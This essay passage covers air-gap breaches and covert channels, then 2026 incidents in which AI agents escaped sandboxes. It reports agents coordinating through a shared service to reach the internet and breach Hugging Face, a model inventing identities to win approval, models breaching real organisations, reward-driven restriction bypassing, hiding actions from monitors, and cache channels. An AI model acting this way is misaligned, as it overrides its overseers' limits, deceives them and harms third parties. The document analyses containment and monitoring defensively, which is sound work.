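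Most of the toolkits let the attackers work from a distance. They first infected a connected computer, often with an ordinary malicious email, and then waited for someone to move a drive between it and an isolated one. About half of the toolkits could only carry data out. Their malware on the isolated side followed fixed instructions, such as collecting certain types of document, which the attackers could not change. The other toolkits could also carry commands in, but most understood only a few.

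Controlling an isolated machine through a drive that an employee carries is slow. If the employee moves the drive once a week, the attacker has to wait at least a week for the result of each command, and can try about 52 commands a year one after another. The attack stops while the employee is on holiday. But a single drive can hold many gigabytes, so one successful trip may be enough to steal a whole archive.

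Isolated machines can also be breached without malware. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network onto rewritable CDs and gave them to WikiLeaks. The network had no direct connection to the internet, but Manning was authorized to read the documents, and the computers had working disc drives.

### Signals measured in laboratories

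An attacker whose code is already on an isolated machine might get data out without a drive, by making the machine produce a signal that a nearby device can detect. Such signals extend Lampson's idea of covert channels beyond the computer. Guri and his colleagues have described many of these channels. Their survey *Mind The Gap* (2024) cites work on leaking data through the noise of fans and hard drives, the lights on keyboards and routers, and the current in power lines.

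The table gives the ranges and data rates that researchers have reported for several channels. Most of the figures come from comparisons in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) and *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025). A channel's highest rate and longest range don't always come from the same test. Every channel requires the attacker's code to be already running on the isolated machine.

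| Signal | Direction | Range | Rate | Time for 4,096 bits | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between neighbouring computers | In or out | 0.4 m | 8 bits an hour | 21 days | Malware on the other computer |
| Fan noise | Out | 8 m | 900 bits an hour | 4.6 hours | A phone listening in the room |
| USB power, watched on an attached device | Out | Line of sight | 1 bit a second | 68 minutes | Administrator rights and a view of the device |
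| Ultrasound to a smartwatch | Out | Over 6 m | 50 bits a second | 82 seconds | Malware on the watch |
| Ultrasound between computers | In or out | 8 m | 166 bits a second | 25 seconds | Malware on the other computer |
| Radio waves from the power supply | Out | 2 m | 1,000 bits a second | 4 seconds | A phone set up to receive them |
| Infrared light to a camera | In | 130 m | 100 bits a second | 41 seconds | A camera on the isolated network |
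| Laser to an indicator light | In | 25 m | 18,200 bits a second | 0.2 seconds | A clear view of the light |
| Radio to a device without a radio | In | 20 m | 1,000 bits a second | 4 seconds | A transmitter and knowledge of the device |

At 1 bit a second, a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about 68 minutes to send, but a gigabyte takes about 254 years. At 1,000 bits a second, a gigabyte takes three months. The diplomatic cables that Manning copied came to about 1.6 gigabytes, which would take some 400 years at 1 bit a second. So these channels suit an attacker who wants a password or a key. A channel that carries at least 40 bits a second can also send typing as it happens, because someone typing 60 words a minute produces about five characters a second, or 40 bits.

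A stolen key isn't much use without the data it unlocks. A 4,096-bit key helps an attacker a lot if they have already copied encrypted files from somewhere else or can intercept encrypted messages, but if they want the archive on the isolated machine, they still have to get it out.

The rates are also harder to achieve in practice than the table suggests. In the smartwatch experiment reported in *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) sent ultrasound from a laptop to a watch 1 to 9 metres away. At 5 bits a second, he recorded no errors at any distance. At 50 bits a second, 12.5 per cent of the bits were wrong at 6 metres and the signal was lost at 8, yet there were no errors at 9. Apart from the lost signal, the error rates are all close to multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each measurement used only about 24 bits. With so few bits, a measurement could show no errors even if the true error rate were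 10 per cent.

Even if only one bit in 1,000 is wrong, a 4,096-bit key arrives intact less than 2 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The sender can correct errors by repeating bits or adding check digits, but then the key takes longer to send.

Some channels also need conditions that would worry a careful owner anyway. Choi and colleagues sent data by switching a computer's USB devices on and off, and read it from a mouse's visible behaviour or a phone's charging status. With a phone, they reached at most 0.25 bits a second. At that rate, a 4,096-bit key would take about four and a half hours, and the phone would keep starting and stopping its charge throughout. A site that lets staff plug their phones into secret computers is also exposed to easier attacks. By contrast, *COVID-bit* (2022), which describes the power-supply channel, notes that the malware can run as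 an ordinary program without high privileges.

Signals sent into an isolated machine may matter more than signals sent out, because attackers have struggled to change the instructions of malware already on such machines. Staat and colleagues tested 14 small devices that had no radio, including a drone and several hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, and all of them could detect radio signals. The copper tracks on a circuit board act as crude antennas, and a part of the chip that measures voltages picks up the changes the signal causes. Software on the device can then decode a message. The researchers achieved 1,000 bits a second over 20 metres, and up to 100,000 in the best case. They recommend shielding and more careful circuit layout.

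Owners can block many of these channels with simple measures. Removing the speakers and microphones prevents them from carrying ultrasonic signals, but doesn't block signals sent through fan noise. Leaving phones and watches outside removes the most convenient receivers. But some signals leak without malware. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that someone outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. Governments had known about such leaks for decades and shielded their most sensitive equipment against them, under standards known as TEMPEST.

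### BadBIOS

In October 2013, the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported that malware he called BadBIOS had been infecting computers in his laboratory for three years. He said it survived when he wiped a machine and reinstalled everything, and that infected laptops kept exchanging data after he removed their wireless cards and unplugged their cables. He said the exchange stopped when he took out the speaker and microphone, so he concluded that the laptops were communicating by ultrasound.

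Each part of this was technically possible. Malware can hide in the BIOS, the software that starts a computer. Within weeks, two researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute published an experiment in which laptops exchanged data by near-ultrasound at about 20 bits a second over almost 20 metres. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone had used this method in Ruiu's laboratory. Sound could have carried messages only between laptops that were already infected, so it could not explain how a clean one became infected.

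Ruiu shared copies of the BIOS and other data, and the people who examined them reported nothing malicious. Nobody else has produced a sample since. *Fansmitter* (2016), the paper from Guri's group on fan noise, still mentions the malware as something that researchers "claimed to find". Ruiu may have misread ordinary faults and background noise, or seen something he failed to capture. Without a sample that others can test, the case doesn't count as evidence that attackers have used ultrasound.

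ESET's review found alleged sightings of attackers using covert channels, but no publicly documented case. ESET advised owners to block malicious shortcuts and autorun files before worrying about these channels. That is sensible advice for most owners, but a government that guards a few very valuable keys has reason to prepare for both.

### Networks that were never isolated

Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cyber operations centre, told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his staff had never found an industrial control network that was fully separate from the company's office network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

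More recently, the security company Dragos reported finding outside connections into the control network in about 70 per cent of its industrial assessments in 2021 and just over half of those in 2022. Companies that pay for an assessment may not be typical, and Dragos sells protection for such networks. A firewall may also control a connection to an office network, so such a connection doesn't necessarily leave the control network open to the internet. But owners can't check how well a connection is protected if they don't know it exists.

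In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant's staff believed that a firewall protected the network, but a contractor's line bypassed it. The worm, which was spreading across the internet, infected the contractor's network and reached the plant through that line. It overloaded the plant's network and disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. Nobody was in danger, because the reactor was already shut down and an older backup display kept working. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the worm exploited six months earlier, but the plant's staff had not installed it.

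There is usually a good reason for connecting an isolated machine to an outside network. A supplier needs to service a turbine without flying an engineer out, the accounts department wants production figures every morning, or a contractor needs access during a repair. But nobody notices when the link is no longer needed, so it stays in place, and the staff who knew about it eventually retire.

The number of links, like the number of flaws in a program, therefore settles at the number added each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. If engineers add two links a year and each lasts five and a half years on average, the plant ends up with 11, the average that McGurk reported. Halving the average lifetime would halve the number of links without refusing anyone a connection. An expiry date on every exception would do this, provided that someone cuts the link when the date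 comes.

An arrangement with several links can be weak even if each link is well protected. If each of 11 links has a 95 per cent chance of being properly secured, and the chances are independent, the chance that all 11 are properly secured is only 57 per cent.

The same thing has happened outside industry. In 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that researchers had found 35 American election systems in ten states connected to the internet, although officials had said such systems were never online. Some counties used a modem to send in unofficial results on election night. The systems that received them were meant to be connected only briefly, but some had stayed online for months. The manufacturer argued that the systems were not really on the internet because they were behind a firewall.

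### One-way links

A data diode can replace some of these connections, such as one that only delivers production figures to the accounts department. Since 2010, US guidance for nuclear plants has called for data to flow only outward from the most critical systems.

The hardware is simple, but most software is designed for a two-way connection. Computers normally confirm the data they receive, and the sender repeats anything that goes missing. No confirmation can come back across a diode, so a program on the sending side stands in for the recipient. It accepts the data and passes it through the diode without knowing whether it arrives. To make up for losses, it may send everything twice. If one piece in 1,000 goes missing at random, sending each piece twice reduces the loss to about one in a million. The pieces are also numbered so that the receiving side can detect a gap and raise an alarm,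 although it can't request the missing piece.

As with the pumping station and the secret archive, an outward diode keeps commands out but can let secrets leave, while an inward diode keeps secrets in but can let commands enter. The whole Slammer worm, for example, fitted into a single 376-byte message and required no reply, so an inward diode would have let it through. It could then have overloaded the network behind the diode as easily as it did the one at Davis-Besse.

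A single diode can block incoming commands or outgoing data, but not both. Installing one in each direction removes both protections, because an attacker could send commands through the inward diode and collect the results from the outward one. The owner could still inspect traffic at those two narrow points, but security would then depend on the inspection software rather than on the hardware.

In the 1990s the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a compromise called the Pump, which sends data into a more secret system and lets confirmations travel back so the sender knows what has arrived. A program on the secret side could leak a message by varying how quickly it accepts data, so the Pump delays the confirmations by partly random amounts. This limits the leak but doesn't stop it completely.

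A diode also controls only the link it is on. An outward diode at Natanz would not have stopped Stuxnet if engineers still brought in software on USB drives. Diodes might have helped indirectly at other sites, because staff who receive readings automatically have one less reason to carry a drive back and forth.

### What the record leaves out

These cases show that attackers can cross air gaps, but not how often they succeed. Lists of breaches leave out the networks that nobody has breached and the attacks that failed, for example because the drive never reached the right machine. If there were 20 known breaches, air gaps would be a poor defence if 100 isolated networks existed, but a very good one if 100,000 did. Nobody knows how many exist, so we can't tell from the known breaches which is closer to the truth.

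Attacks that stopped at the air gap occasionally become public. In October 2019 India's nuclear power company confirmed that malware had infected a computer on the administrative network of its Kudankulam plant. It said the reactor's control systems were on a separate network and unaffected. Isolation may have worked here, but the evidence is the operator's own statement, and the attackers may never have tried to reach the control systems.

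Some successful breaches are also missing from the public record. Security companies discover much malware because their products report suspicious files, but ESET points out that products on isolated networks send no such reports. Several of the 17 toolkits had been active for years before anyone exposed them. For three of the 17, ESET had no sample of the software, only leaked documents that WikiLeaks attributed to the CIA. An intelligence agency that keeps its tools secret and is careful about where it uses them may not appear in the record at all.

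This also limits what we can conclude about sound and radio. None of the 17 toolkits used them, but even if about one toolkit in six did, a random sample of 17 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The 17 also aren't a random sample, because researchers often find toolkits on the connected computers that USB malware passes through. An attacker who sends a key by sound or radio to a phone in the same room might never touch one of those computers.

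The known attackers were mostly states or groups that researchers link to them. SecurityWeek reports that researchers have confidently attributed two toolkits, Ramsay and Retro, to the group DarkHotel. Experts disagree about who was behind others, such as Agent.btz. Criminals have less reason to spend months on one isolated network when they can attack thousands of connected ones, and extortion is harder when they must wait for someone to move a USB drive. A small factory is therefore in much less danger from the methods in this record than an embassy is, provided its air gap is real, which is probably the greater concern.

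## Whether isolation can contain a capable software agent

A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task by running programs and using tools over many steps. Its owner usually runs those programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. An intruder, like the thief who wanted the clinic's records, must first get code onto the machine, but an agent's owner already lets it write and run code there.

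The model usually runs outside the agent's sandbox. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. When an agent escapes, its commands reach machines outside the sandbox, but the model can stay on the company's servers.

Agents can also keep searching for a way out. An agent gets the result of each attempt at once and can try something else, whereas attackers who relied on USB drives to cross an air gap might wait a week for each result. OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but that a newer model built for long tasks often kept looking for a way around the block.

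An owner may run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, and they are much more dangerous if they can share what they find. Suppose an escape takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 10 chance of making each one. If 50 agents work alone, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 5 per cent. If they can share notes, the three discoveries can come from three different agents, and the chance rises to about 98 per cent. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent and can come in any order. Even so, keeping agents apart may matter as much as keeping them off the internet.

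Babcock, Krámar and Yampolskiy surveyed such problems in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), years before anyone had agents like these. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They asked how to build a container in which researchers could safely test a system with unknown abilities and goals. Such a system might have reasons to tamper with its tests, copy itself to the internet, or persuade its operators to do something dangerous. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) therefore covered data leaks, attacks on the container, and social engineering (tricking people into breaking the rules).

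### People as a way out

An agent is useful only if people receive its results, and those results can change what people do. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered an Oracle AI, a superintelligent machine that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted machine but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who talked to it.

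In role-playing games that began in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to test whether an AI could talk its way out of isolation. He played the AI and had a couple of hours to persuade another person, by text alone, to let him out. By his account, three of the five players did. He never published the conversations, and five volunteers in a game are weak evidence about trained staff with real responsibilities. But the players had agreed in advance to try to keep him in, and a capable AI might be more persuasive than a human.

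An owner can make persuasion harder by restricting the form of the agent's answers. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice between ten bridge designs carries about 3.3 bits. But many useful jobs need longer answers. Someone who wants a working program has to accept thousands of bytes from the agent and then run them. The Slammer worm was smaller than that, so a limit on length would give little protection.

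For some jobs, a program can check the agent's output so that no person has to read it. If the owner wants a proof of a particular theorem, the agent can send its attempt to a proof checker, and the owner only needs to learn whether the proof is valid. The checker has to withstand hostile input, but it can be small. Legal advice or a marketing plan can't be handled this way, because a person has to read it to judge whether it is good.

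Agents have already tried to deceive people during tests. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise with one of Anthropic's Mythos models. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour.

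### What gave way in 2026

That exercise was one of several in 2026 in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The operators had set up different boundaries, which failed for different reasons.

| Incident | Intended boundary | What gave way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Containers with no direct internet access, which could install software through an internal service | An allowed service, which had unknown flaws | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
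| OpenAI, September | A training environment with no internet access | A misconfiguration, which let address lookups reach outside servers | An agent sent questions to a public chatbot |
| Anthropic, from April | Security tests that should not have touched real organisations | Misconfigured tests | Models breached three organisations |
| AISI, reported in August | Internet access for use only within the test's task | A permission granted too widely | Agents acted against real people or systems in 10 of 122 runs |

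None of these agents needed to cross an air gap, because each had some working connection to the outside. The agents in the AISI case did not need to find a flaw either. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given them internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. A tester who tried the agent once would probably have seen nothing wrong. If each run independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one such incident is about even over eight runs and 82 per cent over 20. Companies that train agents run them far more than 20 times.

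Less is public about Anthropic's cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) lists Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model as the models involved. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

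OpenAI has published the most detailed account. In the summer of 2026, it was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure what the models could do. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own research network. Many of the sandboxes used the same Artifactory login.

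According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble began in May with training tasks that the agents could not complete. One agent, whose task depended on online files it could not open, tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

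In late June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use took the service down. Responders then discovered the break-in, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaws they had found. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through another unknown flaw. The agents also found a new way to leave messages for one another.

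The agents had inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them along with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

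An experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Axios it was "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this autonomously (*AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

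Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off an alarm there, but staff did not connect these attacks to the break-in and stop the test until the next day. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for 12 days. Outsiders can be fairly confident about the central facts because Hugging Face investigated separately and found that the attacker had taken the same credentials. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, also examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation.

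Tasks that the agents could not do seem to have caused much of the trouble. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

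The owner's training had encouraged the behaviour that the sandbox was supposed to prevent. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round a restriction, which made them more likely to do it again. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to copy the original and received full credit.

Outside experts disagreed about the lesson. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such tests belonged in an environment completely air-gapped from the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy". Both may be right, since an air gap would have closed the route through Artifactory, and stopping the test when the first alarm sounded in June might have done so too.

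### What changed afterwards

OpenAI immediately paused work in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and required every sandbox to use a small virtual machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the company cut standing privileges and removed shared services that might have flaws. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical boundary and staff can't tell within another 30 minutes whether it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

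These rules were soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It found that a misconfigured service would pass messages to the outside, and used it to question a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the monitoring detected this in less than 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than in July, but much slower than the company's target.

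OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it would train such models, and do most of its testing, without access to the live internet. The announcement followed a series of incidents (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The agents now search and browse a collection of saved web pages that OpenAI calls an offline world. They still have browsers and programming tools, but may communicate only with approved agents.

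OpenAI still needs connections to log in to the machines, collect measurements and record what the agents do, so this isn't an air gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically disconnecting the data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted the extra security would be worth the cost. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, which repeats his remarks, also mentions an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who thought sandboxing was harder than the public assumed but still tractable.

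To test the new arrangement, OpenAI had teams of agents attack copies of its research systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes the conditions, which favoured the attackers. The agents ran on some of the company's strongest models, including an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, and had the systems' source code, configuration and notes on possible weaknesses. They aimed to reach the live internet, cross an internal boundary and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner defences had already failed and gave an agent full control of its host machine.

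The agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, and flaws in nearly all the services that still had outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that these flaws gave the agents "limited forms of internet access". Agents in separate virtual machines also exchanged secrets through the processor's cache, a covert channel of the kind Lampson had warned about in 1973. In most tests of such channels, OpenAI had told the agents where to look or how to communicate, and most of the channels were slow.

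OpenAI fixed flaws as the agents found them. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones whose use the monitors would detect.

Other testers and companies made similar changes. AISI paused its riskiest security tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen, and reconsidered how it designs tests. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic had also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models.

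### What outsiders have checked

Most of what is known about OpenAI's new defences comes from OpenAI, but outsiders have checked parts of it.

| Claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials in its own investigation |
| OpenAI's search found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library | Brotli and Node.js released fixes, and the security company Imperva exploited the flaw in a test |
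| OpenAI fixed the monitoring flaws that reviewers reported in its production safeguards | METR and Redwood found the flaws, but have not verified the fixes |
| The offline environment leaves no easy, hidden route to the internet | None |
| AISI has tightened its controls | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, but AISI published the account |

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to review its AI monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from it. They examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the later version works. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only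 a summary that OpenAI had the right to redact.

The Brotli flaw is good evidence that OpenAI's agents can find serious flaws in widely used software. It is much weaker evidence about whether the sandbox will hold, since other flaws may remain.

### The argument that no useful isolation lasts

A pessimist might conclude from all this that isolation is bound to fail. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

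1. Every practical boundary has flaws.
2. A sufficiently capable agent can find them.
3. An agent is useful only if it can exchange information with the outside.
4. So no isolation that leaves an agent useful will last.

This argument is stronger than the one from undecidability because it depends on how engineers build boundaries rather than on what an ideal judge could compute. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models could reliably escape containers with common weaknesses, especially configuration mistakes. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) warns that owners can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

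#### Whether every boundary has flaws

The seL4 kernel, which has a machine-checked proof, is the best reason to doubt that every boundary has flaws. In the helicopter trial, the attackers began with full control of one virtual machine, much as an agent would, and failed to reach the rest of the system. An owner could run agents on a similar kernel and keep everything else that enforces the boundary as small as possible.

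But seL4's proof does not cover timing, so it would not rule out messages sent through the processor's cache. Even a perfect kernel would not have closed the route through Artifactory, because the sandboxes had permission to use it. To benefit fully from a verified kernel, an owner would also have to remove such services or make them simple enough to verify. A service that fetches new packages from the internet on request, stores them and manages logins is much harder to verify than one that only hands out files from a fixed list, which could be very simple.

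#### Whether the agent will find them first

Even if a boundary has flaws that an agent could find, the owner may find them first. The owner can give a copy of the agent's model the boundary's source code and let it search for as long as the budget allows. Similar models tend to miss the same flaws, so a flaw that the copy can't find is probably one that the agent can't find either.

The owner still needs a very large number of tests. If 10,000 independent attempts produce no escape, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a training run with a million attempts would produce about 300 escapes. The real number should be much lower, because the testers are trying to escape and have the plans, while most agents in training are doing their tasks. But the calculation explains why OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on its search and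 has set aside computing power to continue.

The method works less well when the agent is more capable than any model the owner can test with. During training, the newest model may become more capable than the ones that tested its sandbox. OpenAI expects later models to find currently unknown flaws. An owner could pause training at intervals and have the partly trained model attack a copy of the sandbox, but this test would also need a sandbox that can contain that model.

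#### Whether usefulness needs a live connection

An agent needs information from outside, but not necessarily a live connection. It can practise searching on a saved copy of the web, which can't pass its messages to the real websites, and it can install most of the software it needs from a saved collection of packages. Staff can bring in new copies through a one-way link.

Copies become outdated and always leave something out. This affects security because agents tended to start probing when something they needed was missing. The first attempt on Artifactory came from an agent that couldn't open a linked file, and the one in September came from an agent whose search had failed. Owners therefore have a security reason to remove impossible tasks and to let agents report that they are stuck without losing credit.

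Offline copies also suit training better than ordinary work. A customer who wants an agent to book a flight has to let it contact the airline. The owner can restrict the agent to the airline's site and require approval before it pays, but safety then depends partly on how the site and the customer respond to it.

#### Whether isolation has to last

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how quickly agents find flaws compared with how quickly owners fix them. If the chance of an escape stays at 1 per cent a month, the chance of at least one escape in ten years is about 70 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every month, the total chance never exceeds about 2 per cent. Stronger models raise the monthly chance, and testing and repair lower it, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

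A boundary that eventually fails can also be useful, because it forces the agent to make attempts that a monitor can detect. If the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, an agent that needs 30 attempts to escape has a 4 per cent chance of getting out unnoticed. An agent that needs five attempts has a 59 per cent chance. Monitoring therefore helps least against the most capable agents. An agent that can hide its actions from the monitor, as METR and Redwood found to be possible, is even more likely to escape unnoticed.

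Someone also has to act on an alarm. In June an alarm sounded the day after agents took control of Artifactory, but staff let the test continue. A delay of two and a half hours, as in September, would have been short enough to interrupt the 13-hour takeover at Hugging Face, but it might be too long to stop a faster agent. Stopping a run automatically would avoid the delay, but it would also interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

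The pessimist's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a single unmaintained boundary, but it doesn't show that a succession of maintained ones must fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, takes a similar position. It advises against relying on sandboxing alone, and combines it with monitoring, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and training that makes models less inclined to break rules.

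Some evidence suggests that an agent's instructions strongly affect how often it attacks other systems. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside it has reproduced them. Even a 100-fold reduction would leave 10,000 attacks where there would have been a million. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, argued in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the boundary must be outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't override it. The two approaches are compatible, since an agent that rarely tries to escape gives the boundary fewer chances to fail.

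### A hypervisor that can cut the cables

Most of these measures add protection to machines designed for other purposes. In *Guillotine* (2025), James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali instead proposed designing a hypervisor, and the special hardware it would need, specifically for AI models that might threaten humanity.

Guillotine would run the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory, to stop the model from observing the hypervisor through a shared cache. The hypervisor could inspect the model, but the model should not be able to learn how the hypervisor works or what it is doing. The model could communicate with disks, networks and other devices only through the hypervisor.

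The designers assumed that even this might fail, so they added physical defences like those in nuclear power stations. Staff could use a mechanism to disconnect the network cables, and no software on the model's side could reconnect them. As a last resort, staff could destroy the machines, for example by flooding the data centre.

Guillotine remains a proposal. Engineers would have to design processors, memory, network cards and storage that leak nothing useful to the model, and build them in the quantities that large AI models need. Some of the parts exist separately, including verified kernels and one-way links, but the software that drives AI chips is far larger than seL4. Someone would also have to decide when to cut the cables. A company that shut down a data centre after a false alarm could lose a lot of money, so its staff would have a strong reason to wait, as OpenAI's staff did in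 June.

Disconnecting a machine also doesn't undo what an agent has already sent out or left behind. On 19 July, in a separate test at OpenAI, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator control, though they had taken no part in the original break-in.
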